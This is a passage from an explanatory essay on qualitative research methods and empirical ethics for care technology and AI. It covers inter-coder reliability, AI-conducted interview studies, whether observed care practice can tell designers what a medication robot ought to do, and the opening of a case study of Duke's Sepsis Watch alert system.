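Another researcher might have coded the same notes differently. One way to find out is to have two people code the same passages and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

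κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the code. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether the code "keeps meal going" applies to each.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 passages, so p_o is 0.80. Each coder says yes to 30 percent of the passages. By chance, both would say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of them and both would say no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. The coders achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is moderate on a common scale by Landis and Koch.

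When a code is rare, kappa can be low even if the coders agree on most passages. If both coders say yes to 2 passages, both say no to 92, and each says yes alone to 3, they agree 94 percent of the time. But p_e is now 0.905, so kappa falls to 0.37. Guven and colleagues had a similar result when two coders rated the relevance of interview answers on a five-point scale. The coders gave the same score 93 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that suits ordered scales, was only 0.37 because nearly every answer scored a 5. They sensibly took the high scores to mean that the answers were on topic, and did not use the ratings to distinguish between them.

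Value codes are often rare. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), two researchers coded three interviews for values and calculated kappa separately for each code. Kappa was 0.00 for a code that appeared three times and 1.00 for a code that appeared once. The weighted average of 0.67 seems acceptable but does not show this spread.

The coders also have to work separately. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* warns that coders who develop their codes by discussing passages cannot use those same passages to measure agreement and need a fresh set. Even when coders agree, their coding may be wrong, since reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, as *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) explains. For example, two coders who had never heard about the Parkinson's tablets might agree perfectly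 that Dina was cutting corners.

### Why many ethnographers reject the measure

McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, looked at papers on human–computer interaction and computer-supported cooperative work published between 2016 and 2018. They found that only about one in nine of the qualitative papers reported a measure of agreement between coders.

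Some researchers may skip measuring agreement between coders to save work, but there are also principled objections to measuring it. An ethnographer who has spent six weeks in the dining room knows that Mr H. eats alone when his neighbour is in hospital. A second coder who has only the notes doesn't know this, and the two may disagree for that reason. Ethnographers could raise kappa, a measure of agreement, by choosing codes that anyone can apply, such as "taps screen", but those codes reveal least about values. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that researchers who apply a fixed codebook should report agreement, but that agreement is the wrong test in reflexive thematic analysis, where the researcher's own interpretation is the instrument. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) quotes a stronger view, that for many methods such measures "may even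 be outright harmful".

The importance of agreement between coders depends on the claim. A researcher who reports that staff made 22 early entries during meals should be able to show that someone else would count the same 22. The Parkinson's cases are more important than agreement on labels as evidence that staff did this to protect residents' company.

Ethnographers who do without kappa rely mainly on other checks, none of them foolproof:

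- Reflexivity means examining how the researcher's own background and position affect what she notices and what people tell her. Joshi and colleagues ask this about her relations with herself, with her participants and with the scholars who will read her. A researcher whose own father was in a care home should consider whether she is too quick to forgive Dina. But a confession at the start of an article does not correct the analysis, and readers may have no idea how to adjust for it.
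- Long presence lets her see the same situation many times and notice exceptions. It may also make her fond of the staff.
- In checking with participants, she shows them her interpretation. Dina might point out that Mr H. chokes on tablets unless he has eaten. But she might also agree out of politeness, or deny something true because it could cost her her job. Bob Anderson says that researchers must ask participants, but that participants are not necessarily the best judges of what they are doing.
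- An audit trail is a record of how the codes and themes changed. It would show that the researcher once believed staff were protecting residents' company in every case, and what made her change her mind.

*How to Analyse Interviews* adds a test for readers. Anyone who speaks the language should be able to check the analyst's description against the extract. This works well for a conversation printed in full, but less well for a field note, because the analyst chose its words.

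Jerolmack and colleagues describe a dispute over how open ethnographers should be. One side wants them to name their sources, check facts and perhaps share raw data, while the other fears that this creates a false sense of objectivity and endangers vulnerable people. In their collection, researchers who had studied students' sexual practices argued that students would have disclosed less if the data were public, and that removing every identifying detail would have made the rest meaningless. Ethnographers can compromise by publishing the coding scheme or naming the place but not the people, though in the care home even naming the place could get Dina dismissed.

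### Threats to validity

Field researchers usually study a few sites, and seldom choose them at random. Much of the best-known work on hospital alerts, for example, concerns a single system, Sepsis Watch. In studies of care robots, a home that admits a researcher is probably better run than one that refuses, or more pleased with its robot. The researcher can reduce this problem by adding a second home that differs from the first, ideally one that tried the robot and returned it. She should also report who turned her down. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points to COREQ, a 32-item reporting checklist for interview and focus-group studies. Researchers created it because qualitative papers routinely left out who conducted the interviews, how the interviewers knew the participants and how many people refused.

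A researcher who enters a care home through its manager takes on obligations to the manager, who decides which corridors she may visit, introduces her to the staff and may ask to read the draft. If she arrives with the manager, staff will reasonably wonder whom she reports to. It helps to agree in writing, before the work starts, that the home can correct facts but not veto findings. She can also reach people through a trade union, a relatives' group or former employees, who have less to lose.

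People also behave differently when someone is watching. In the first week of observation, Dina may let the robot finish every reminder. Staying longer helps, because few people can keep up a performance for months, especially when two colleagues are off sick. The researcher can also compare her notes with traces that people leave when she is absent, although the obvious trace here is the robot's log, where Dina has been entering false times. The first week's performance still shows what staff think an outsider would regard as good care.

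The researcher's own role can also affect what she reports. If the robot's manufacturer is her client, she has a reason to find problems that a software update would fix. If she helped design the robot, she will want it to work. If she came as a critic, she may not record the resident who likes its voice. Some ethnographers don't aim for neutrality. Jerolmack and colleagues cite the sociologist Howard Becker, who urged his colleagues in 1967 to give up the myth of neutrality. Jessica Sorenson, who studied robot engineers, has argued for using ethnography to provoke engineers to reflect.

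A researcher can take a side and still do accurate fieldwork, as long as she records what embarrasses her own side. Disclosing who funded the study is a minimum, but it doesn't change the findings. It would help more to have a colleague with a different stake search the same notes for counterexamples.

### Generalising from one care home

A six-week study of one home cannot show how common early entries are in other homes, even if it records 31 of them instead of 10, because they all come from the same dining room. To find out, researchers would have to count early entries across a sample of homes.

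The researcher can try to carry over a mechanism, an account of how certain conditions produce a certain result. When staff can enter only "taken" or "refused", when "refused" has consequences they think undeserved, and when nobody checks, they will enter "taken" and do what they think is right without recording it. This account isn't specific to tablets or to this home. If it is right, false entries should become less common in a home where the screen also offers "later". If staff there keep making them, the account is wrong or incomplete. The manager may, for example, count every "later" against them.

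A study of one site can also refute a general claim. A single home where nobody opens the robot's messages shows that notifying the overseer does not always prevent harm, but it cannot show how often notification fails.

Explaining a mechanism always involves some theory, however. Bronislaw Malinowski, who more or less invented modern fieldwork, spent most of three years during the First World War on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. The islanders sailed hundreds of miles to exchange apparently worthless necklaces and amulets under strict rules, and he concluded that the practice held their society together. The details came from his fieldwork, but his conclusion also depended on functionalism, the theory that customs exist because they meet social needs. As Bob Anderson notes, ethnographers can use other theories. Someone could accept all of Malinowski's observations and reject his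 explanation, just as a reader could accept every note about Dina and think the real cause was too few staff at lunchtime.

### Interviews conducted by AI

Interviewing takes a lot of time, which is one reason qualitative studies are small. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews by text chat. Anthropic (2025) tested it on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people who did creative work. Researchers gave it their aims and hypotheses and edited the interview plan it drafted. It then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. A researcher analysed the transcripts with Anthropic Interviewer's help, and a separate AI tool grouped the answers into themes and counted them.

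The results show the limits of self-report. In the interviews, 65 percent of participants said AI mainly augmented their work, meaning it collaborated with them, and 35 percent said it mainly automated it. When Anthropic analysed actual conversations with Claude, 47 percent were augmentation and 49 percent were automation. The two samples consisted of different people, and users may revise Claude's output after the chat ends, so the difference does not prove that anyone misdescribed their work. But a study based only on the interviews would have made AI use look noticeably more collaborative.

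The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), was far larger. The tool interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in 70 languages in one week. Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. Everyone got the same main questions, with follow-ups that depended on their answers. The follow-ups produced answers that a questionnaire might have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the tool asked what that would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. One office worker in Colombia, for example, had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

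Claude also classified the answers and picked out representative quotations. It gave each person a single main category for what they wanted, so someone who wanted quicker e-mail to be home for supper was counted under only one of those two wishes. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who already found Claude useful, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns.

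Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that interviewing by AI is not qualitative inquiry, even if it produces qualitative data. In the words of the article's original title, AI interviewers "can produce only data, not meaning". They give three main reasons. The tool works from fixed instructions and cannot respond to tone, demeanour or the unspoken relationship in an interview. It has no positionality, meaning no body, life history or social position from which to understand someone or be understood. It also cannot be reflexive, so readers have no account of how the interviewer's assumptions influenced what people said.

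Human interviewers also follow guides, and Anthropic's tool adapted its follow-up questions, so fixed instructions don't clearly separate the two methods. They differ more in how much the study as a whole can change along the way. A fieldworker who hears about bus passes on Monday can ask different questions on Tuesday, and may decide that she is studying the wrong thing, whereas Anthropic put one set list of questions to 80,508 people.

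The evidence on positionality is mixed. Cotter and colleagues suggest that someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer with a similar background. *MimiTalk* (2025), which presents another AI interviewing system, cites research in which people answered more candidly through an anonymous digital interface than to a human interviewer, particularly on sensitive topics. Dina might admit the false entries more readily to a machine than to a professor, provided she was sure her manager would never see the transcript.

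The people who run the tool can supply some reflexivity. Anthropic lists the limitations of its first study, including that other researchers might have emphasised different things, and it published all the transcripts with participants' consent. Most ethnographers cannot offer as much. The company's position is the greater worry, because it used its own product to ask customers about products like it and to classify their answers. Anthropic also says that the findings help shape Claude and that it shares insights with policymakers. An outside team using the same tool would not have this problem.

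Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer and analysed 41 interviews, all by text chat. In roughly the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65 percent more text. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups. Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the system, reports averages of 3.8 for the human interviews and 3.5 for the AI ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few interviews the team could not rule out a true difference of up to three quarters of a point. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. The team had to discard four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated itself and in one case produced long passages unrelated to the interview.

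This experiment does not settle the dispute. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and they could only type, so they could not use the tone and demeanour that Cotter and colleagues consider essential. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own server, and much stronger ones exist. Participants in another study noticed some of the problems the critics predicted. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), most respondents found the AI interview clear and comfortable, but 19 of 66 thought its questions were too generic, and 19 thought it was not sensitive enough to their answers. The paper advises against relying on such interviews alone for sensitive topics.

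No human team was going to conduct 80,508 interviews in a week, so Anthropic's realistic alternative to an AI interviewer was a questionnaire. The AI's follow-up questions are an improvement on that, but they don't replace observing people in person. Dina could tell an AI interviewer that she gives every tablet on time, and the robot's log would show the same, but a researcher in the dining room might see otherwise.

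## Can observed practice tell us what a machine ought to do?

Suppose the researcher has finished the study in which she watched Dina hold back Mr H.'s tablet until his pudding. The robot's manufacturer asks her what its next model ought to do. How much she can say depends on which of three claims about fieldwork is true.

The weak claim is that fieldwork supplies facts people need to apply principles they already hold. She could tell the manufacturer that the screen has no way to enter "later", so physicians are reading false records. Anyone who thinks a medication robot should keep patients safe can then conclude that the screen should be changed. The middle claim is that fieldwork also reveals moral problems that argument had missed and gives people reason to revise their concepts. She could point out that staff are protecting the residents' company at table, which is not among the three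 duties in the Andersons' program. The strong claim is that practice is itself a source of norms. On this view, the robot ought to wait for the pudding because the people who live and work there have settled the matter that way.

Willems and Pols (2010), in *Goodness! The empirical turn in health care ethics*, describe Dutch research that roughly fits each claim:

- Weak: Opponents of euthanasia had predicted that if doctors could end the lives of patients who asked for it, they would eventually do so for patients who had not asked. Researchers who survey Dutch practice every five years tested this prediction and repeatedly rejected it. That removes one argument, but someone who thinks euthanasia is wrong in itself can accept the finding and change nothing.
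- Middle: A team interviewed professionals and pregnant couples about a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. The test examined every chromosome, so it also turned up abnormalities that nobody was looking for, some of them mild or hard to interpret. The interviews showed that people needed to discuss again what the test was for. A narrow test makes sense if it only serves decisions about abortion in a few well-defined conditions, but parents might also want to prepare for a child with a milder disorder.
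- Strong: Pols followed nurses and patients in psychiatric and elderly care. She found that nurses had at least five ways of understanding a patient who did not want to wash, each with its own view of how to respond. The study treated the people involved as the experts on ethics and gave professional ethicists "one voice among many".

### What each claim assumes

The case for fieldwork rests on four premises:

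1. A principle alone does not determine what to do in a particular setting.
2. What does determine it includes roles and routines that an outsider could not guess.
3. Fieldwork finds these better than other methods do.
4. The solutions that participants arrive at carry some moral weight.

The weak and middle claims do not need the premise about moral weight. A complaint may alert a designer to a problem even if the person complaining has handled it badly. The middle claim also requires that readers of the findings can recognise a moral consideration they had overlooked. The strong claim needs all four premises.

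A defender of principles can reply that a principle fails to settle a case only because nobody has made it detailed enough. "Respect the resident's wishes" could become "respect them unless delay is dangerous", with further clauses for mealtimes and visitors. That is partly right, but somebody has to learn that mealtimes matter before writing the clause. The premise shows that principles depend on information from the setting, and it leaves open whether a good enough principle could eventually include all of that information.

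"Could not guess" is probably too strong. Anyone who has eaten in a care home might guess that residents dislike interruptions, but it would be harder to guess that staff enter false doses, or that they make an exception for the woman with Parkinson's disease. Designers could test the premise by writing down what they expect before the fieldwork starts. If the researcher finds nothing in six weeks that isn't on their list, the fieldwork was unnecessary.

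Fieldwork is better than other methods for some tasks but not all. The Moral Machine, an enormous online survey about imagined car crashes, collected far more judgements than any ethnographer could, but only on questions its designers had thought to ask. Fieldwork is better at finding questions that researchers did not expect.

### An older dispute in medical ethics

Medical ethicists have been arguing about these premises for more than thirty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* describes the "applied ethics" model, in which someone imposes a general theory such as utilitarianism on a problem to try to resolve it. Many of the machines in the 2020 survey work in much the same way, except that a program applies the theory.

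Hoffmaster (1992), in *Can Ethnography Save the Life of Medical Ethics?*, argued that this model was flawed in itself and did not fit work in the field. He thought the strength of that work lay in its close analysis of particular cases and the circumstances that produced them. He wanted to make room for ethnographic studies of moral problems in health care, and for moral theory that responds to their findings.

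Hoffmaster later blamed moral philosophy itself. *From applied ethics to empirical ethics to contextual ethics* (2018) argues that bioethics took over philosophy's habit of deducing conclusions from principles, and that this was too abstract to capture real moral issues. In IJFAB's podcast *FAB Gab Episode 8 with Nora Hämäläinen* (2021), the philosopher Nora Hämäläinen discusses her reply that moral philosophy already offers a rich and complex ethics, for instance in what feminist ethicists have been proposing for decades. If she is right, Hoffmaster's complaint applies only to one style of argument.

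Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist at Harvard, was less willing to take a side. In an essay in Dædalus' *Bioethics and Beyond* (1999), he separated the moral, meaning whatever matters most to people in a particular place, from the ethical, meaning reflection that aims to hold everywhere. Ethical reflection can miss what is happening in a particular place. For example, bioethicists treated informed consent as an overriding condition for HIV vaccine trials in poor African villages, where few people were likely to know what a placebo was and some may not have thought of joining a community-wide activity as an individual decision. Requiring consent also did nothing to change the economic policies, made elsewhere, that left most villagers with no hope of treatment for AIDS.

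But Kleinman also thought that local morality can be utterly unethical. He cited reports of communities in Rwanda where every Hutu took part in killing Tutsi neighbours and relatives, and nobody inside objected. Criticism of such a community has to come from outside it.

Kleinman proposes a four-step process for hospital ethics consultations. First, the ethnographer states her own moral position. She then describes what is at stake for the people involved, how they reason about it, and how she would judge it. Next, she compares these accounts. Finally, she brings them to a discussion among everyone concerned, who decide what to do. Kleinman says that it is not her job to resolve the conflict, and acknowledges that the discussion may turn out badly. His proposal doesn't explain how to tell a good resolution from a bad one, which is what a machine's designer most needs to know.

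Benham (2003), in *The Descriptive and the Normative in Bioethics*, made a similar complaint about a collection of social-science essays that Hoffmaster had edited. He thought the essays excelled at showing how families, hierarchies and the mass media shape medical decisions, and that bioethicists should read them. But he thought only one explored how people should use this knowledge to make better decisions.

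The exception was an essay by the sociologist Charles Bosk, which gave Benham a reason to doubt that description and prescription would ever fit together. Ethnographers win people's trust and then, to some extent, betray it when they publish their interpretations, whereas bioethicists usually belong to the hospital and have to keep its confidences. Benham added that an ethnographer withholds judgement at the point where a bioethicist has to make one. These conflicts between the two jobs are real, but they don't show that the two kinds of knowledge are incompatible. One person could do the fieldwork and another could make the judgements, or the same person could do both at different times.

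Researchers have struggled to agree on how to combine empirical data with moral analysis. Salloch, Schildmann and Vollmann (2012), in *Empirical research in medical ethics*, found that a significant proportion of published empirical studies did not connect their data with any moral analysis. Davies, Ives and Dunn (2015), in *A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies*, looked for methods of using data to answer moral questions and found 33 distinct methods in 33 publications, according to *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships*.

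### The insulin pump and the clarinet

Pols has since developed her approach into what she calls an anthropology of everyday ethics, which she applies to technologies used in care. In *Making things specific*, Pols (2024) describes Carola, who has managed type 1 diabetes since she was 11. Carola used to have an insulin pump that measured her blood sugar constantly and injected insulin when she needed it. The pump would do well on most lists of duties, because stable blood sugar prevents both sudden collapse and long-term damage. Carola gave it up because she found that it made her check her levels too often and put the disease at the centre of her life, when she would rather spend the time playing the clarinet. She now pricks her finger five times a day and injects herself with a pen.

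Her doctor lectures her when her readings are too high, so she has started timing her measurements to avoid the lectures. Like the robot's log in the care home, her record now misleads the doctor who relies on it.

Ethicists usually act as what Pols calls watchdogs, formulating criteria for what to do in complex matters. She thinks they are needed, but she also wants "sniffer dog" ethicists who find out which values matter in a practice and which of them run into trouble. Carola's story supports the middle claim well. A designer who had thought only about health and autonomy might learn from it that a device can do its job and still take up too much of someone's life. A pump that showed its readings less often might suit Carola better.

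*Towards an empirical ethics in care* (2015) suggests that researchers can challenge one care practice by comparing it with others that embody different ideas of good care. Such a comparison would show what Carola gains and loses by giving up the pump for the pen. But to judge whether she was right to switch, somebody has to weigh an evening of music against a higher risk of complications in thirty years. Pols says that she wants to ground reasoning about what ought to be done in empirical research, but that her 2024 article is mainly about how people work to achieve something good.

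### Grounded ethics

In *Where Can We Find an Ethics for Scale?*, the consultants Dull, Ntavelou Baum and Hughes (2020) propose a bolder approach for technology companies, which they call grounded ethics. A company would study how the relevant people resolve similar dilemmas in their daily lives and base its ethics on that, rather than choosing a moral theory and applying it.

The theory comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that morality consists of social facts that a researcher can observe, mainly through sanctions, the consequences of breaking a rule. If people scold a man for filming strangers on a train, they reveal one of their moral boundaries. Durkheim also held that a moral act has to seem desirable to the person doing it, so Dull and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on individuals' experience of choice and conflict.

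They make three complaints against normative ethics, by which they mean deciding from assumed moral truths how people should behave.

The first is inconsistency. Companies pick their own principles, and when Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI guidelines, they found no principle common to them all. That is a demanding test, however. The survey also found that the guidelines were converging on five principles, including transparency and privacy, though they differed on what these meant. Field studies in different societies would presumably differ too.

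Dull and colleagues also complain that principles lack nuance. Many people in their firm's studies did not mind companies collecting even their home addresses, but an Amazon Echo that beeped unexpectedly during a private political conversation at home provoked immediate anger. This is their most persuasive complaint, because a general rule about "sensitive data" could easily have got both cases wrong. However, people may have been relaxed about their addresses because they did not know what companies could do with them.

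Finally, they argue that principles don't account for future change. Tinder might never have succeeded if its founders had followed the early internet's warnings about meeting strangers, while Google misjudged how people would react to a camera in a pair of glasses. These examples show that a company can misjudge what the public will tolerate, which is different from doing wrong.

The same problem affects the use of sanctions as evidence. In one experiment, the consultants' firm arranged a trivia night and gave one team high-tech-looking glasses and all the answers. The team pretended to receive information through the glasses and kept answering correctly. The other teams did not complain during the rounds, but there was uproar when it was time to award prizes. Dull and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to call out an abuser until the stakes rise. An observer who left before the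 prizes would have reported that everyone accepted the glasses. However, the experiment cannot separate objections to the glasses from objections to cheating, since the teams would surely have been just as angry about answers on a slip of paper.

Sanctions can mislead a researcher about whether someone did wrong. A wrong may go unpunished because people don't know about it, or because they depend on the wrongdoer and don't dare to punish him. A community can also punish someone who has done nothing wrong. If the care home's manager dismissed Dina over her false entries, a researcher who observed this sanction would still have to ask whether Dina deserved it.

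All three authors worked for ReD Associates, a consultancy that advises companies on this kind of question, so they had a commercial interest in the method. They acknowledge that nobody has fully tested their framework, and they ask how to stop such research from becoming a "rubber-stamp" for products. They propose presenting findings as trade-offs, including the moral harms to the people affected, so that executives have to weigh them instead of receiving a yes or no. That should make a report harder to oversimplify, but a company could still consider the harms and go ahead. Grounded ethics seems promising as a way to predict public anger, but to support the strong claim, its proponents would also have to show that what people accept is right.

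### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed that writers on morality tended to move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. In the care home, the same step would lead from "staff wait until the meal is over" to "the robot ought to wait until the meal is over". The conclusion does not follow, because people also do things at work that a robot ought not to copy, such as gossiping, which is common in most workplaces.

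This objection does not affect the weak claim, in which the principle provides the "ought" and fieldwork provides only the facts. Those facts can still make a large difference, as in Kleinman's account of Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who treated patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis in Haiti and Peru. The World Health Organization and many health ministries had long regarded the disease as untreatable in poor countries. Farmer found that bureaucratic indifference and corruption had undermined treatment programmes. Once reformed programmes gave patients intensive nursing and family support, many recovered, and the international agencies changed their strategies. Nobody has a duty to provide a treatment that cannot work, so by showing that treatment could work, Farmer changed what health agencies ought to do without needing a new moral principle.

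The middle claim is also fairly safe. A designer who learns that the robot disturbs the residents' company at meals must still judge that company matters, but most people will do so as soon as someone mentions it. This may be why bioethicists readily accept such uses of fieldwork. In *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics*, Mihailov, Provoost and Wangmo (2022) analysed interviews with 25 bioethics researchers about eight possible aims of empirical work. All 25 accepted two of the aims, understanding the context of an issue and identifying ethical issues in practice.

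Willems and Pols come closer to defending the strong claim, because they reject Hume's distinction. They argue that describing the ethical content of a practice is already normative, since participants invent and pursue goods within it and the researcher makes a normative choice in deciding what to study. Both points are true, but a practice can be full of values without those values being correct, and a researcher's good reasons for choosing a topic do not justify what she finds there. The ethicists Jonathan Ives and Heather Draper seem to have the better position. *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships* reports that they accept that facts and values are mixed in practice, but still think researchers have to avoid the logical error.

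A defender of the strong claim can avoid it by adding the premise that when experienced people have weighed a problem, had real alternatives, seen the results and listened to everyone affected, their solution is probably a good one. This makes the argument from practice respectable. The premise is itself a disputable moral claim, but it is plausible, and a fieldworker can check whether its conditions hold. In the dining room, some of them do. Dina has seen what happens to Mr H. when he takes his tablet with his pudding. But she hasn't had a "later" button as an alternative, and the physician, who is also affected, has had no say because he doesn't know.

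On this premise, practice is evidence of what is right, much as a doctor's experience is evidence of what will work. The premise is not that practice makes anything right, although that is what "a source of norms" literally means. Sometimes practice does seem to make things right or wrong. If a home has always kept Sunday afternoons free for visitors, families plan around it, and a robot that starts interrupting them wrongs them in a way it would not in a home without that custom. But the wrong depends on a general principle, that one should respect people's reasonable expectations, and the custom determines what that principle requires in that home.

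Zigon's *How Is It Between Us?* (2024) presents an entire ethical theory, relational ethics, that grew out of nearly twenty-five years of fieldwork in places from Moscow to Vancouver. He says that virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism each arose in response to an earlier upheaval and no longer suit a world of algorithms and distant connections. But a theory from another age isn't necessarily false. Zigon also developed his own theory through critical engagement with existing ethical theory and drew heavily on phenomenology, so it didn't come from observation alone. His work shows that fieldwork can prompt moral theory, but not that practice can replace it.

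### When accepted practice is wrong

Experienced people can be wrong for a long time. Pols mentions that psychiatrists used to treat homosexuality as an illness, and that the Dutch psychiatric society has since apologised. These were trained professionals who saw their patients regularly. An ethnographer who had recorded their solutions in 1950 and treated them as norms would have given the prejudice more authority.

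The premise about experienced people can account for this case, because the psychiatrists did not give proper weight to what their patients said. But this explanation relies on a standard of fair hearing that did not come from the clinic's own practice.

Analytical argument also has limits. Pols cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on duelling, slavery and the binding of Chinese women's feet. People already knew the arguments against each practice, but codes of honour kept it going. A philosopher could have proved foot-binding wrong without finding out why mothers still did it. Fieldwork could have explained why, which anyone hoping to end the practice would have needed to know.

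Acceptance is harder to interpret when people have no good alternative. Kleinman discusses Nancy Scheper-Hughes's ethnography of a violent slum in north-eastern Brazil, where some mothers faced the slow starvation of even their healthy children. They neglected infants weakened by repeated diarrhoea and let the sickest die so that the others could live. Scheper-Hughes explained this without justifying it, and recorded local people who criticised and resisted it. It would be wrong to conclude that mothers ought to let sick infants die. At most, the practice is evidence of what people think is the least bad of several options that nobody should have to face.

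The same mistake is possible on a much smaller scale with a machine. Suppose staff delay giving residents their tablets at lunch partly because there are only two staff for thirty residents. If a robot's software copied their timetable, the robot would go on working around the staff shortage after the home had hired more people, unless somebody remembered why the timetable existed.

People's preferences may also have adapted to the situation. The philosopher Jon Elster, who popularized the idea of adaptive preferences, compared them to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The woman who stopped minding the care home's robot may have adapted in this way. Asking her again will not help much, but the home could switch the robot off for a month and then let her choose whether to have it back. If she is relieved and refuses it, her earlier acceptance probably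 meant little. Researchers can also talk to new residents, who have not had time to adapt, and to people who have moved out.

But it would be insulting to assume that every contented person with few options is like the fox who decided the grapes were sour. Carola has adapted to diabetes, which is sensible because the disease will not go away, and she is entitled to her opinion about how to live with it. Adaptation is more suspect when someone else could remove the constraint and benefits from leaving it in place. For example, a company that uses the robot to save money on night staff has an interest in hearing that residents have got used to it.

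### Relativism and the researcher's own values

Kleinman defends what he calls a constrained relativism, which he thinks most anthropologists share. He rejects as madness the idea that, because norms come from local practice, each place is right by its own standards and nobody can criticise it from outside. The researcher first tries to understand a practice in its own terms, then compares it with others and judges it. She also looks for people inside the community who already object, because an outsider's criticism carries more weight if it supports theirs. On this view, relativism is mostly advice about the order of these steps, and the researcher has to find the standard for the final judgement elsewhere.

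A researcher may bring a moral conclusion to her study, and a reader may then mistake it for a finding. This can happen even in quantitative studies. Willems and Pols describe a trial in which some American intensive care units held regular ethics discussions and others did not. The units with discussions gave fewer inappropriate life-saving treatments to patients who died soon afterwards. Almost all the published letters about the trial objected to the suggestion that such treatment is always misplaced when the patient dies, a moral judgement the researchers had built into what they counted.

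Kleinman wants ethnographers to state their position at the start, which warns readers but doesn't give them a reason to agree with it. *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative* reports more demanding standards from a group of European scholars, which require researchers to say how they chose their theoretical position, explain and justify how they combined it with the data, and be open about how they carried this out. For the care home study, that would mean adding a paragraph arguing that company at meals justifies giving a tablet late, so that readers who disagreed would have an argument to answer.

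### Reflective equilibrium

Most philosophers who want to use both principles and particular cases turn to some version of reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with their considered judgements about cases, meaning those they make calmly and with adequate information, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to believe. In the wide version, they also consider background theories, such as theories of how people's preferences form. They continue until everything fits together, and start again when a new case doesn't fit.

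Fieldwork gives philosophers cases and judgements they would not otherwise have. Suppose a designer believes that medical records must be true and, after reading the study, also believes that Dina treats Mr H. well. These beliefs conflict because Dina makes false entries. The designer could relax the principle, condemn Dina, or change the machine. If the screen offered "later" as an option, Dina could treat Mr H. well and keep an accurate record. Philosophers rule out this kind of solution in most of the dilemmas they invent by stipulating that the circumstances are fixed.

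A harder test is a practice that all the participants accept and outsiders condemn. In an imaginary care home, the robot reports every refused tablet to the resident's eldest son, who decides what happens next. Residents, sons and staff all approve, but outsiders think it outrageous that a competent adult needs her son's permission to refuse a pill. The killings in Rwanda do not qualify, since the victims plainly did not accept them, and a community can always look unanimous if one leaves out the people it harms.

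Under reflective equilibrium, the outsiders must first understand the practice they are condemning. The residents may explain that nurses come and go while their sons have known them all their lives, and that they would rather have one trusted person decide. In that case, they have used their autonomy to delegate a decision, as people do when they give a relative power of attorney. The outsiders can keep their principle and withdraw their objection, as long as any resident can change her mind.

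The researcher should check this by asking the home to let each resident choose who receives the reports. If half quietly choose the nurse, the apparent approval was misleading and the outsiders were largely right.

But suppose nobody chooses the nurse, not even a woman whose son bullies her. She says it is not a mother's place to choose. She understands the alternatives, and further fieldwork turns up nothing that either side had overlooked. The outsiders may discount her acceptance as an adaptive preference, because they believe women and men have equal authority over their own lives. The residents may believe family order matters more, and regard the outsiders as people who have adapted to loneliness. Each group's judgements, principles and background theories can fit together, so coherence alone will not show which group is right. The outsiders therefore have to argue for equality directly,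 and they must answer the residents' acceptance but need not defer to it.

The manufacturer still has to ship a robot. Letting each resident choose in private who receives her reports would not be neutral, because it adopts the outsiders' belief that the choice is hers.

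## Hospitals: the human work that makes an alert usable

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can develop within hours and lead to organ failure and death. Treatment follows a standard protocol, but no single test confirms the condition, and experts reviewing the same cases often disagree about which patients have it. Many hospitals have therefore installed software that warns staff of possible cases. An early system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of its notifications.

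Duke's next attempt was Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Nurses began using it in the emergency department on 5 November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* page. Researchers studied its introduction closely, and much of what they recorded was the work nurses had to do to get doctors to pay attention to it.

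### From the model to the physician

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how an alert reached a doctor:

1. Every hour, the model uses the patient's electronic record to estimate the risk that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours.
2. An iPad app shows patients with a risk above 60 percent in red and those who already meet the criteria in black.
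3. A rapid response nurse, whose usual job is to give extra help with patients around the hospital, checks the iPad from outside the emergency department. She phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient.
4. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks the treatment on the app and follows up when a step is missing.

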